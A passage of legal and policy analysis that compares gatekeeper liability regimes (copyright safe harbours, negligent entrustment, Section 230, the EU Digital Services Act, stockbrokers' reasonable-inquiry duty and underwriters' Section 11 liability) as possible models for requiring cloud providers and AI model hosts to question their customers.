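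The DMCA's safe harbours also do not require a service to monitor users or look for infringement. Courts have held that "red flag" knowledge under the DMCA must concern specific infringing activity. The term "red flag" is much broader in US export guidance.

Taamneh may also discourage companies from checking. The Court described the platforms as passive partly because there was no reason to think they had carefully screened content before users uploaded it. Google was the only company alleged to have examined ISIS material. It supposedly reviewed and approved videos before sharing advertising revenue, but the claim failed because the complaint did not say how much money was shared or how many accounts were involved. The Court did not say that screening creates liability, but a company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that a record of reviews would help plaintiffs.

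A general duty of inquiry would therefore usually need a statute, or a regulation under one. In Cox, the Court observed that Congress ordinarily imposes liability for another party's wrong "expressly". In Taamneh, it found no duty on communications services to cut off customers after discovering that they were using the service for illicit ends. It added that even if such a duty existed, breaching it would not amount to aiding and abetting the terrorist attack in that case. Lawmakers who want companies to question their customers should attach a penalty for failing to do so, because existing doctrines may not provide one.

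### Negligence and entrustment

The Cox decision concerns copyright, so it does not settle when a company is negligent or what an exporter must find out under export law. A barred company that rents chips may never infringe a copyright. The decision also leaves vicarious liability for copyright infringement in place, which requires neither intent nor knowledge, as Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* notes. Cox itself was protected from that claim because it charged a flat fee. A model host that charges for each image it generates might find it harder to deny that it profits directly from infringing ones.

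Negligence is the more promising route for physical harm because it doesn't require intent. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), considers it the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. People generally have to take reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical injury, which can include the risk of enabling a criminal to injure someone. In 2008, for example, the Florida Supreme Court recognized that an organization holding anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and misuse.

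But judges often rule that sellers of ordinary goods owe no such duty. Ramakrishnan cites decisions that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences. Judges are reluctant to let juries second-guess how every shop screens its customers. General computing power looks more like a car than like anthrax, since most buyers have ordinary uses for it, but a model that could help a novice make a pathogen looks more like anthrax, particularly if the company hands over the weights.

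Under the narrower doctrine of negligent entrustment, a supplier is liable for giving someone a thing if it knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient was likely to use it in a way that put others at unreasonable risk. The textbook case is lending a car to a friend who is obviously drunk. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American common law, distinguishes "reason to know" from "should know", and the latter can imply a duty to find out. Negligent entrustment therefore resembles a red-flag rule more than KYC, because the supplier can't ignore warning signs but doesn't have to investigate every recipient.

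This doctrine would be hard to apply to the firm with no website, because its thin record might suggest a front company but not that anyone will be hurt. The doctrine also developed around physical objects, so courts would have to decide whether it covers rented computing time or a downloaded file.

Ramakrishnan describes a hypothetical case that comes closer to a duty of inquiry. A developer considers a model too dangerous to release but gives a copy to an outside tester. An insider at the tester steals the model and uses it to cause harm, and adequate checks beforehand would have exposed the problem. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law could hold the developer liable. The argument is persuasive for one recipient of an exceptionally dangerous model, but it would be much harder to extend to thousands of routine customers.

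Negligence law also covers purely financial loss and emotional distress only in narrow circumstances, so many victims of fraud or fake sexual images would have no claim. When a barred company trains a model, there may be no injured person who could sue. The strongest negligence claims would involve harm from weapons or from cyberattacks that cause physical damage.

Even then, victims have to prove what caused the harm. If an attacker used a downloaded model, victims may be unable to show which one. A host that runs the model itself may have logs that identify it, so a host that keeps good records can be easier to sue than one that lets users download models. Ramakrishnan sees a similar problem with safety testing, because a developer's records can show that it knew of a danger. Under a negligence rule, the developer also risks being found careless for not testing, which reduces the problem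 but doesn't remove it. This is partly why he wants regulators to oversee testing before any harm occurs.

He rejects the view that developers should owe nothing when others misuse their models, but does not say how far their liability should extend. Until courts decide more cases, a cloud provider or model host can't know how much it must question customers to meet the standard of reasonable care.

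### Section 230 and AI-generated output

An online service may also have a defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law in which Congress overrode the Prodigy decision. Section 230 prevents courts from treating a service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It has exceptions for federal criminal law, sex trafficking and intellectual property, so Cox could not use it against the record labels.

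Lawyers disagree about whether Section 230 covers text or images that an AI model generates. Its protection applies to material from "another information content provider", which the law defines as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, explains why this definition is hard to apply to a chatbot. The user starts the conversation but does not write the answer, the developer builds the model but does not choose the words, and the model is not a legal person. A company could argue that its model only responds to users' requests with material drawn from other people's writing. The counterargument is that the model composes something new, which makes the company that runs it at least partly responsible. The statute's wording favours the counterargument, since partial responsibility is enough to lose protection.

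By April 2026, no court had settled whether Section 230 covers AI-generated text, and Tran wrote that month that nobody had seriously raised it in such a case. OpenAI could have raised it after ChatGPT falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement, but it won under ordinary defamation law instead. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, the family argued that the chatbot was a defective product. The judge let the case proceed and was not persuaded that the chatbot's output was speech. Ramakrishnan reports that the parties later settled, which ended the chance of a ruling on appeal.

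The defence should be stronger for a host that only stores other people's model files than for one that runs a model and produces the harmful image itself, but it may not block a duty of inquiry for either. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld a Santa Monica ordinance that barred home-rental websites from taking bookings for unregistered properties. The websites had to check a city register, but the court held that this did not require them to monitor what users posted. The same reasoning could support a law that made hosts verify a customer's identity before a sale.

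Congress could also override state laws of this kind. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from holding AI developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models". Tran expects specific design requirements to survive such a law more easily than broad duties of ongoing monitoring, which developers could describe as punishment for what users do. On that reasoning, an identity check at sign-up, which is fairly specific, would be easier to defend than liability for failing to notice later misuse.

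### The EU's bar on general monitoring

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act (2022), hosting services, which include cloud computing and web hosting, are not liable for illegal material that a customer stores unless they know about it and fail to act quickly. In a claim for damages, being aware of facts that make the illegality apparent counts as knowing. Hosts must let people report illegal content, and a report counts as knowledge if a diligent host could recognize the illegality from it without detailed legal analysis. Internet access providers like Cox have wider protection, which generally doesn't depend on what they know.

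In the United States, the Take It Down Act (2025) gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image, real or AI-generated, after a valid request from the person it shows. The duty applies to platforms where users share material, so it does little about the apps and models that produce the images.

The Digital Services Act also rules out any general obligation to monitor what customers store or transmit, or "actively to seek facts or circumstances indicating illegal activity". A law that made hosts investigate every customer for signs of crime might well violate the second part of this rule. Asking for a name and business registration is different, and the Act itself requires online marketplaces to collect such details from traders. A host that investigates voluntarily and in good faith does not lose its protection from liability merely for doing so, but it still has to act on what it finds.

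European data protection law can require more. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a false advertisement on Russmedia's online marketplace that presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. Russmedia removed it less than an hour after she complained, but other sites had already copied it. The Court held that Russmedia should have identified advertisements containing sensitive personal data before publishing them, and checked whether the advertiser was the person described. The EU's liability exemption for hosts did not excuse Russmedia from these duties. The ruling concerned a marketplace that published advertisements for its own commercial purposes, and it may not apply to a cloud provider that only stores a customer's files.

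## The stockbroker's duty to ask where shares came from

Technology companies often have little legal reason to question their customers, but American stockbrokers have a strong one. A broker who sells unregistered shares for a customer can break the law without knowing it, and the usual way to avoid liability is to ask reasonable questions before the sale. This duty is the closest legal model for a duty of inquiry in AI.

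### How the brokers' exemption works

The Securities Act of 1933 generally forbids anyone to sell shares to the public unless a registration statement, which discloses the company's finances, is on file with the SEC. Registration matters most for penny stocks, the low-priced shares of very small companies, because buyers may have no other reliable information. Promoters of a "pump and dump" scheme need a broker to sell their shares. They get a large block of penny stock cheaply, spread exciting news about the company and sell as the price rises, leaving the buyers with shares worth very little.

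According to staff guidance in the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions about a Broker-Dealer's Duties* (2014), a regulator has to prove only that no registration statement covered the sale, that the defendant directly or indirectly sold or offered the shares, and that the sale involved the mail or some other interstate channel. The defendant's intent is irrelevant. The defendant then has to prove that an exemption applied.

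Most ordinary investors are exempt when they sell their shares. The exemption does not cover the company or an "underwriter", a term that extends well beyond investment banks to anyone who gets shares from the company, or from the people who control it, in order to pass them on to the public. A promoter who takes a million shares as payment for advertising and sells them the following week would probably count.

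The broker needs a separate exemption, which Section 4(a)(4) of the Act provides for unsolicited customer orders. It applies only if, after reasonable inquiry, the broker is not aware of circumstances indicating that the customer is an underwriter or that the sale is part of a distribution by the company. A broker who is deceived despite investigating properly can keep the exemption, but one who asks no questions loses it, even if honestly ignorant, and is liable if the sale turns out to be unlawful.

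### What a broker has to ask

How much a broker must ask depends on the sale. In a 1962 release that courts still quote, the SEC said a broker can usually go ahead when a responsible customer with no known ties to the company offers a modest number of widely traded shares. A broker must make a "searching inquiry" when someone offers a large block of a little-known share and seems reluctant to disclose where it came from. FINRA's *Unregistered Resales of Restricted Securities* (Notice 09-05, 2009) quotes a stricter passage from the same release. If large amounts of an obscure, unregistered share appear on the market within a short time, brokers must assume the shares come from the company or its controllers unless they know of another source.

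The SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of ACAP Financial, Inc* (2013) lists six routine questions that the agency has recommended since 1971. The broker should find out whether the customer has connections with the company, bought the shares on the open market, is their true beneficial owner, has inside information, is selling the same shares through other brokers, and is wealthy enough to own shares of that value. The broker should also know basic facts about the company, such as its address, business, principals and financial condition.

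A note to Rule 144(g), an SEC rule on resales, lists seven matters that a broker's reasonable inquiry should include.

| What the broker should find out | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| How long the customer has held the shares | A quick resale suggests that the customer got them in order to pass them on |
| How the customer acquired them | Shares that came privately from the company usually carry limits on resale |
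| How many shares of the same class the customer and connected sellers have sold in the past three months | Several small sales can add up to a public distribution |
| Whether the customer intends to sell more by other means | The order may be one piece of a larger sale |
| Whether the customer has solicited buyers or arranged for someone else to do so | Ordinary investors rarely recruit buyers |
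| Whether the customer has paid anyone in connection with the sale | The payment may be for promotion |
| How many shares exist, or how many usually trade | A block can be small in dollars and still huge for its market |

Rule 144 also gives customers a safe harbour for reselling "restricted" shares, which are mostly shares acquired privately from the company or its affiliates. In the version published by the SEC (2016), a holder with no control over the company has to wait at least six months if the company has been subject to the SEC's reporting requirements for 90 days or more, and at least a year if it has not. Insiders have to meet further conditions. Because the waiting periods are fixed, the broker can check whether a customer has held the shares long enough.

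The red flags are also fairly specific. SEC staff mention customers who deposit a large block of recently issued shares in an obscure company, sell soon after depositing them, repeatedly deposit more of the same shares, or help to promote them. FINRA adds certificates on which the company's name has changed, a sudden rise in demand for a rarely traded share, a company that was only a shell when it issued the shares, officers who also run many similar companies, and missing SEC filings. FINRA warns firms not to use its list as a "roadmap" for compliance, since a sale can be suspicious in ways nobody has listed.

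A broker can't meet the duty by collecting assurances. The 1962 release says it is not enough to accept the "self-serving statements of his sellers and their counsel" without checking whether the facts are otherwise. Other intermediaries also handle the shares, including the transfer agent, which keeps the company's register of shareholders, and the clearing firm, which settles the trade. Neither their failure to object nor the absence of a restrictive legend (a printed warning that the holder may not resell the shares without registration) proves that the sale is legal. The SEC explained in 1971 that a little-known company and its officials, lawyers and transfer agent may themselves be trying to deceive the broker.

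### Two brokers who relied on other people

Jacob Wonsover was a broker at Paine Webber, a large Wall Street firm. Between August 1989 and October 1990 he opened accounts for nineteen supposed shareholders in the company Gil-Med. Its founder, Shimon Gibori, had given him their names. Some of these people did not exist, and others no longer owned the shares. Wonsover sold 924,000 unregistered shares for them, almost as many as the 1,050,000 that Gil-Med had registered for public trading.

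Henderson (2000), in *Jacob Wonsover, Petitioner v. Securities and Exchange Commission, Respondent*, describes warning signs that Wonsover had little excuse for overlooking. Fourteen of the nineteen customers gave Gil-Med's headquarters as their address. Several had the same home address in Tel Aviv and the same bank references. Gibori delivered their paperwork and collected their cheques. Wonsover replied that he had sent every sale to Paine Webber's restricted stock department, which he said approved each one after contacting the transfer agent, lawyers and auditors. But when the department hesitated, he phoned repeatedly to hurry it, once falsely claiming that the shareholders were poor and needed the money.

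The appeals court upheld Wonsover's six-month suspension. It held that a broker who relies on others to make the inquiry does so at his own risk, even when they work for the same firm. That seems fair here because only Wonsover dealt with Gibori directly, so he was in the best position to ask about the shares. He also could not produce the worksheets on which Paine Webber's brokers normally recorded how a customer had acquired restricted shares. The court also held that his violations were "willful", because in this part of securities law the word requires only that the broker meant to make the sale, not that he knew it was illegal.

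World Trade Financial, a much smaller broker, made a more ordinary mistake. iStorage was a new company with no earnings and a loss of $205,000, and it had gone public by merging with a shell company. Three large shareholders got a law firm to write a letter saying their shares did not need restrictive legends. The letter wrongly said that none of them had recently owned 10 percent of the company, when each had owned 12.5 percent. The transfer agent removed the legends anyway, and the shareholders used some of the shares to pay three promoters.

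Between December 2004 and March 2005, World Trade sold more than 2.3 million shares to the public for those promoters and wired them about $295,000. Its broker, Frank Brickell, earned roughly $9,270 in commissions. Brickell admitted that he did not inquire where the shares came from, although he knew that the customers had received them for advertising services (Gould, 2014, *World Trade Financial Corporation v. U.S. Securities & Exchange Commission*). Most of the other warning signs were on a public website.

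Brickell's supervisors thought investigating was the transfer agent's job. They also admitted that neither the transfer agent nor the clearing firm believed it was investigating on World Trade's behalf. Several gatekeepers handled the same shares, and nobody had checked them. World Trade argued that the whole industry relied on third parties like this. The court found no good evidence of such a custom and said it would not have been a defence anyway, partly because firms could otherwise compete to set the lowest standard.

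### One sale, from routine questions to refusal

Suppose a retired teacher deposits 400,000 shares in a small battery company and asks her broker to sell them. The broker asks the routine questions first, and the teacher says that she bought the shares privately from the company fourteen months ago for $40,000, has no connection with its managers and is not selling through anyone else. Because the company does not file reports with the SEC, Rule 144 requires her to hold the shares for a year before selling them, which she has done if her answers are true.

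The broker then looks up the company. It has ten million shares, but only about 5,000 change hands on a normal day, so her block equals eighty days of trading. The price has also risen from 10 cents to $1.50 since the company began issuing press releases last month. A large block of a thinly traded share and a sudden price rise are both red flags, so the broker now has to make a searching inquiry.

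The broker asks for the purchase agreement and proof of payment. The agreement is fourteen months old, but a bank statement shows that the customer paid only five months ago. Under Rule 144 the waiting period begins when the buyer has paid the full price, so she is seven months short. She sends a lawyer's letter saying that she has held the shares for fourteen months. The letter does not help, because the lawyer relied on her word and the broker has a bank statement that contradicts it.

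She could still qualify for an exemption other than Rule 144. But the bank statement also shows that the company's chief executive sent her the $40,000 the day before she paid. She says it was a loan and refuses to show any papers. The broker now has good reason to believe that she is selling on the chief executive's behalf, and has to refuse the order.

A broker who turns the customer away may still have to file a suspicious activity report with the US Treasury, according to Regulation Tomorrow, a law-firm blog. Brokers have to consider filing one when, for example, they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that a transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. If the bank statement had instead shown a payment from the teacher's own savings fourteen months earlier, the broker could probably have relied on the same two documents to make the sale.

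### The enforcement record

Regulators have fined brokers many times what they earned in commissions. World Trade and its staff paid $110,000 in fines, nearly twelve times the commissions on the iStorage sales. In a case against another broker, Midas Securities, the fines came to $130,000 on commissions of $2,200.

ACAP Financial, a penny-stock broker in Salt Lake City, sold shares in Greyfield Capital, a defunct Canadian company that two con men had taken over using its former president's signature stamp. ACAP's customers deposited 55 million Greyfield shares, depositing the first less than a week after the company issued them. Greyfield stock had traded only four times in nearly three years, 1,530 shares in all. ACAP had no written procedure for deciding whether it could lawfully sell a customer's shares, and Gary Hume, its compliance officer, admitted that he had never disapproved a trade.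 FINRA fined the firm $100,000 and Hume $25,000, and suspended Hume for six months.

One of two large cases in 2014 involved a current and a former subsidiary of the online broker E\*TRADE. The SEC (2014) announced in October that the firms had sold billions of penny-stock shares for three customers between March 2007 and April 2011. The customers kept depositing newly issued shares in obscure companies, described them as "freely tradable", sold them and immediately wired the money out. Without admitting or denying the findings, the firms agreed to repay more than $1.5 million in commissions and interest and to pay a $1 million penalty.

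That penalty was much lighter than World Trade's relative to the commissions earned. The firms earned about $1.4 million in commissions, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis, and paid the SEC less than twice that. Counting only commissions and payments to the SEC, a broker that expected the same terms would expect to profit unless it thought the chance of being caught was more than about half. Legal fees and lost reputation make the real cost higher.

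On the day of the settlement, the SEC also published the results of an examination of 22 brokers that often sold shares in very small companies. More than 80 percent received letters listing deficiencies, and the examiners referred the overwhelming majority for possible enforcement. Most firms had a written policy that mentioned reasonable inquiry but gave staff little guidance on how to carry one out. Some firms had not collected enough information on how customers acquired their shares, and others had failed to report suspicious activity. The SEC had chosen firms in the riskiest part of the market, so the results can't be applied to brokers in general. Still, many of these firms were not following a duty that was by then more than fifty years old.

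Better firms had shown that careful checks were practical. FINRA's 2009 notice describes brokers that required customers to complete a questionnaire, had someone independent of the first reviewer approve the sale, and kept checking afterwards for repeated sales from related accounts. The independent approver was supposed to investigate the customer and the company, not just confirm that the file was complete.

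Brown Brothers Harriman, a New York bank and broker, had a harder problem because many of its customers were intermediaries. FINRA found that from 2009 to mid-2013 the firm handled at least six billion penny-stock shares, many of them for undisclosed clients of foreign banks in countries with strict bank secrecy. The firm often did not know who owned the shares, how the owner had got them or whether the owner had ties to the company that issued them. The sales produced at least $850 million for its customers. In 2014 FINRA fined the firm $8 million, then its largest fine for failures in anti-money-laundering controls. It also fined and briefly suspended the firm's former compliance officer.

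The Brown Brothers case was mainly about money laundering, though it included a finding that the firm had inadequate controls against unregistered sales. More recent penalties have been larger. Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN, the SEC and FINRA Assess an $80 Million Penalty* describes a 2026 action against the broker Canaccord Genuity as the largest ever against a broker under the Bank Secrecy Act. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that led the action, said Canaccord's weak customer checks had let in customers including a man whom the SEC later barred from the penny-stock business for frauds he committed while his account was open.

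These cases show that regulators can detect and punish brokers who don't ask, but not how many frauds the duty prevented, because there is little public record of the fraudulent customers a broker turned away, and they may have gone to a less careful firm.

### The complaint that nobody knows what is enough

E\*TRADE's firms did make checks on their customers, but the SEC found the inquiry inadequate. The firms visited two of the customers' offices several times and studied the trading in shares those customers had already sold. Later they introduced an "Enhanced Due Diligence" review, in which they collected a lawyer's letter for each deposit, checked that the lawyer was not on a list of banned attorneys, looked at six months of prices and searched the internet for signs of promotion.

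The law firm Eversheds Sutherland objected, in JD Supra's *What Does It Take to Make the SEC Happy?*, that the SEC's settlement left it unclear to other brokers whether the firms' office visits would have been adequate if made earlier, or what further step would have satisfied the agency. Eversheds suspected that the SEC was judging with hindsight, and perhaps raising the standard through a settlement instead of a new rule.

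The SEC responded mainly by pointing to flaws in the lawyers' letters. Nearly all of them relied on unsupported statements by the customers and the companies, and almost half did not cover every element of the exemption they invoked. Some described facts from which the firms should have realized that the customer had not held the shares for long enough. The firms also knew other facts that cast doubt on what the lawyers had been told. An SEC official drew the general lesson that firms must "do more than check the box".

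*Keeping the Wolves from Wall Street*, a briefing from the New York Institute of Finance, a training company, draws a more usable test from the settlement. A broker with customers like these should rely on a lawyer's letter only if it sets out the facts in enough detail to support its conclusion and the broker's own investigation has found nothing to contradict them.

The SEC has the stronger argument about E\*TRADE. The firms did a great deal of checking but didn't settle the one question that mattered, which was how the customers got the shares. An office visit shows only that a customer exists, and a price chart shows only how a share has traded. Eversheds is right, though, that no rule specifies when a broker's searching inquiry is complete. SEC staff guidance requires the broker to be "reasonably certain" that an exemption applies, and says this depends on the circumstances.

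According to Morgan Lewis, a broker that can't satisfy itself that the sale is exempt cannot legally make it, a point the staff guidance left out. This makes clear what brokers must do when they are unsure, but the consequences fall on customers, some of whom will be lawful holders of obscure shares. Rule 15c2-11, which requires brokers to review information about a company before quoting a price for its shares, can burden the same people.

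Penalties are uncertain too. FINRA reserves suspensions like Hume's for "egregious" cases, and the SEC has defined that word case by case. Gorsuch (2015), in *ACAP Financial, Inc.; Gary Hume v. United States Securities and Exchange Commission*, upheld the sanctions. ACAP and Hume disclaimed any argument that brokers lacked fair warning of what "egregious" meant. Gorsuch added that the SEC's open-ended way of weighing many factors might be open to challenge, but they had not challenged it, so the court decided neither question.

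### Why brokers can carry out the duty

The duty is manageable largely because the violation it is meant to prevent is narrow. A broker has to decide only whether this customer may sell these shares without registration, not whether the company is honest or its shares are worth buying. Underwriters of a public offering have a much wider task because they investigate the company itself.

The broker also needs only a few facts to settle the question, and nearly all of them concern past events. A purchase agreement, a bank statement and a count of the company's shares are often enough. Customers can lie about these things, but they may then have to forge documents or recruit accomplices, which gives a careful broker more to notice. For example, one of Gibori's forged certificates had a misspelled surname.

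Finally, the broker can stop a particular sale, because the customer can't complete it through that broker until the broker acts. The public loses nothing if the broker takes another day to ask for a document. A customer who goes elsewhere meets another broker with the same legal duty, although not every broker takes it seriously. A broker that refuses the order prevents that sale without having to monitor what the customer does next.

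## Underwriters, auditors and whether the threat of liability reaches them

Unlike brokers, the investment banks that underwrite an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, must check most of what the company tells investors about itself. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can recover their losses from the banks and the company's auditor if those checks were inadequate. Few gatekeepers face a harsher penalty on paper, but somebody else usually pays it.

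### How Section 11 works

Section 11, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, lets investors sue if a company's registration statement misstated an important fact or left out one needed to keep it from being misleading. They can sue the company (the "issuer"), its directors, everyone who signed the statement, the underwriters, and any accountant or other expert who certified part of it. Investors don't have to prove that anyone lied, and they usually don't have to show that they relied on the statement.

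The issuer is strictly liable. It can argue that an error was too small to matter or that something else caused the loss, but it cannot escape liability by showing that it was careful. Every other defendant has a due diligence defence if it proves that it investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true. Reasonableness is judged by how a prudent person would manage their own property. An auditor is normally liable only for the accounts it certified. An underwriter has to investigate everything that no expert has certified, but it may rely on audited accounts unless it had reason to think them false.

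An investor who buys shares at the offer price of $20 and sells them for $12 before suing can claim $8 a share, minus any part of the fall that the defendants prove had another cause. An underwriter's liability is capped at the total price of the shares it sold to the public, which can be hundreds of millions of dollars in a large offering. Up to that cap, investors can generally collect the whole sum from an underwriter if the other defendants have no money.

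### Unchecked answers at BarChris

BarChris, a builder of bowling alleys, sold bonds in May 1961 that investors could convert into shares. The registration statement listed the company's unfilled orders at $6.9 million, when the correct figure was $2.4 million. It also omitted that many customers were behind on their payments and that BarChris would spend about $1 million of the money raised on old debts.

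The Southern District of New York's *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp* (1968) was the first detailed court ruling on the due diligence defence. One defendant, Grant, was a BarChris director and the company lawyer who drafted the registration statement. The judge accepted that Grant believed the statement was true, but Grant had never asked to see the contracts behind the $6.9 million figure. When the treasurer told him that some committee meetings had been too routine to write up, he did not ask for the notes, which recorded a long discussion of customers' unpaid debts. In March, he asked whether the company still owed its officers money, and they told him it had repaid them. They lent it more in April, and he did not ask again.

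The court expected Grant to check whatever was easy to check, and to "test oral information by examining the original written record", but not to audit his client. If a customer says it needs chips for work with a hospital, a cloud provider could likewise ask to see the contract.

The underwriters also lost. According to FindLaw's *Underwriter Due Diligence*, a major reason was that the lead underwriter had delegated much of its investigation. The court reasoned that making underwriters liable would give investors no extra protection if the underwriters could simply take management's word.

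### WorldCom and the limits of an audit

WorldCom, a telephone company, sold about $5 billion of bonds in May 2000 and $11.9 billion more a year later, according to Weil's *Worldcom And Beyond*. Its largest expense was carrying calls and data over other companies' lines. In 2001 its senior managers hid part of this expense by recording it as investment. WorldCom went bankrupt in July 2002, and its corrected accounts included about $76 billion of adjustments.

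The banks that sold the bonds had a better excuse than Grant, because Arthur Andersen had audited WorldCom's annual accounts and the managers had hidden this part of the fraud from Andersen too. Judge Cote (2004), in *In Re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation*, still refused to dismiss most of the claims against the banks. As the law firm Proskauer (2005) told its clients, the ruling meant that reliance on audited accounts "may not be blind" when there are red flags. The investors' main example of a red flag was that WorldCom reported spending a smaller share of its revenue on line costs than its competitors did. Cote left a jury to decide whether that should have made the banks suspicious.

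The banks also had "comfort letters" from Andersen about WorldCom's quarterly figures. These did not count as an expert's certification because Andersen had not audited those figures, so the banks had to investigate them independently.

The banks settled, so the jury never had to decide. *Breaking the Banks* (2005), an article on the website of a law firm that represents investors, reports that 17 underwriters paid more than $6 billion. Andersen and WorldCom's former directors and officers paid only about $126 million. The threat of liability reached the underwriters here, partly because they had far more money than anyone else the investors could sue.

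### How often gatekeepers pay

WorldCom was an unusual case. Emily Strauss, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, compared 3,805 American IPOs from 1997 to 2019 with 261 lawsuits that investors filed over IPOs between 2000 and 2019 under Section 11 or a related provision. Her paper, *IPO Gatekeeper Liability*, is a preliminary draft dated January 2025.

| | Underwriters | Auditors |
|---|---|---|
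| Lawsuits that named them | 205 | 16 |
| Lawsuits in which they made an identified payment | 7 | 9 |
| Average identified payment | $5.9 million | $8.2 million |
| Does the issuer usually repay them? | Yes | No |

These figures may be too low, because Strauss could count only payments that the records attributed to a particular gatekeeper. The figures still show that underwriters and auditors avoid paying in different ways. Investors' lawyers name the underwriters in almost four out of five lawsuits but rarely get money from them. They seldom sue auditors, but more than half of those they do sue pay.

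The underwriters' identified payments average about $11,000 per offering across all 3,805 offerings. American banks commonly charge 7 percent for a mid-sized IPO, or $7 million if the company raises $100 million. But this average leaves out the worst disasters. Strauss's data exclude WorldCom, whose underwriters paid roughly 150 times as much as all seven payments combined, because it was an established company selling bonds. Strauss notes that studies covering later offerings by established companies have found more claims against auditors. Such companies can sell securities at short notice, which leaves gatekeepers less time to check.

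### Weak deterrence or good screening

A low number of payments by gatekeepers doesn't show whether the threat of liability works. If the threat worked perfectly, gatekeepers would check carefully, false statements would be rare and investors would have little to sue over. But there would also be few payments if gatekeepers knew that they could be careless and get away with it.

Some of Strauss's results suggest that underwriters screen companies well. Only 85 of the companies went bankrupt within three years of their IPOs, and only 16 corrected their accounts because of fraud. Underwriters may also stop a bad offering before anyone can sue over it. In 2019, the office-rental company WeWork withdrew its IPO after its underwriters insisted that it disclose conflicts of interest. The legal scholars Donald Langevoort and Hillary Sale credit the underwriters' fear of liability, although investors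 were also losing interest in the shares.

To separate the two explanations, Strauss looked for offerings in which gatekeepers had probably done a poor job:

- Of the 16 companies that corrected their accounts because of fraud, only one had an auditor that investors sued under the Act. That auditor paid $12 million of a $17 million settlement.
- The sample includes 243 IPOs by Chinese companies, whose regulators stop them from giving outsiders many of the documents needed for a proper check. An underwriter made an identified payment in only one of those cases.
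- In 950 IPOs, the US audit regulator punished the company's auditor within the next five years. Investors sued the auditor over just three of those offerings.

These results weaken the explanation that gatekeepers rarely pay because they are rarely careless. Still, the signs of carelessness are imprecise. Most of the 950 IPOs involved very large accounting firms, whose misconduct may have been unrelated to the offering. A Chinese company may also have told investors the truth even though nobody could check its statements.

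### Who pays instead

Strauss's tentative explanation begins with indemnities. In almost every underwriting contract, the issuer promises to repay the bank for losses and legal costs from the offering. Several federal appeals courts have refused to enforce these promises for securities claims, because a bank that expects repayment has less reason to check. Issuers generally honour them anyway, perhaps because they will need the bank again. Auditors have no such protection, because the SEC does not consider them independent if a client has promised to cover their losses.

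If issuers' indemnities protect the banks, banks should pay more often when the issuer is bankrupt and can't honor them. In Strauss's data, underwriters paid in 3 of the 17 lawsuits against them in which the issuer went bankrupt within three years of its IPO, but in only 4 of the other 188. They paid in about 3 percent of cases whether or not the local courts had refused to enforce indemnities. Seven payments are too few to prove either pattern, but both fit Strauss's account.

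The other part of the explanation is how class actions work. The lawyers who bring them pay the costs themselves and earn a share of whatever they recover. To overcome a due diligence defence, they may have to spend months going through a bank's files. Even if the case against the bank is good, it is quicker to settle with the issuer, which has no such defence and usually has insurance. Strauss found only seven underwriters that had raised the defence. This is one reason to consider alternatives such as capped strict liability, which would remove the need to investigate each gatekeeper's conduct.

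Auditors are an even less attractive target because they have a reputation for fighting weak claims rather than settling them. The law may also be moving in their favour. In November 2025, a federal appeals court held that an auditor was not strictly liable for alleged misstatements in a client's IPO, according to *9th Circ. Ruling Clarifies Auditor Liability For IPO Errors* (Rissier, Papay and Hacker, 2025).

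Investors continue to sue underwriters. InvestmentNews' *Investors sue Goldman, Morgan Stanley and 11 banks over Via IPO* describes a 2026 lawsuit over Via, whose shares had fallen nearly 70 percent below their offer price. The investors allege that none of the 13 banks investigated adequately. If the case follows the usual pattern, Via or its insurer will pay any settlement.

### Why underwriters still check

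If underwriters almost never pay, they need some other reason to spend so much time investigating. Strauss surveyed lawyers who work on share offerings, but only about ten replied, so the results are little more than anecdotes. Of those who replied, 89 percent ranked establishing a due diligence defence among the top two reasons, and 67 percent ranked protecting the bank's reputation with large investors among the top two. In a newer abstract, Strauss (2025) calls gatekeeper liability in IPOs "largely theoretical" and suggests that reputation and lawyers' professional norms sustain the checking.

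Tuch and Seligman (2022) give the law more credit, arguing that the threat of liability, together with concern for reputation, made underwriters almost full partners in verifying what issuers say. The disagreement is smaller than it looks. If lawyers insist on careful checks because of Section 11, the law is changing what banks do even though banks hardly ever pay. But that habit has had more than ninety years to develop. Cloud providers under a new duty would start without it, so a penalty that regulators rarely imposed would probably have less effect.

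### Italy's 2007 law

In April 2007, Italy adopted its first statute on civil liability for false prospectuses, the documents that describe an offering to investors. Boreiko and Lombardo (2017), in *Prospectus Liability and the Role of Gatekeepers as Informational Intermediaries*, compared Italian IPOs before and after the change. After the statute, companies more often hired one of the four largest accounting firms, and their lead underwriters had better reputations. Fewer international banks took part. Underwriters' fees fell, which is surprising if the banks thought they were taking on more risk.

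The study also looked at underpricing, the sale of IPO shares for less than investors turn out to be willing to pay. A company that fears lawsuits might underprice deliberately, because a low offer price makes a later fall below it less likely and limits the damages if one occurs. Boreiko and Lombardo found only weak evidence that underpricing increased in Italy. American studies have had conflicting results. In 1988 Seha Tinic found more underpricing after the 1933 Act than before it. Philip Drake and Michael Vetsuypens reported in 1993 that companies whose investors sued had underpriced about as much as similar companies that were not sued. But in 2002 Michelle Lowry and Susan Shu found that companies at greater risk of a lawsuit underpriced more, and that this reduced the risk. If they are right, liability can change a company's behaviour without making anyone check more carefully. A cloud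 provider might likewise respond to liability by raising its prices or buying insurance.

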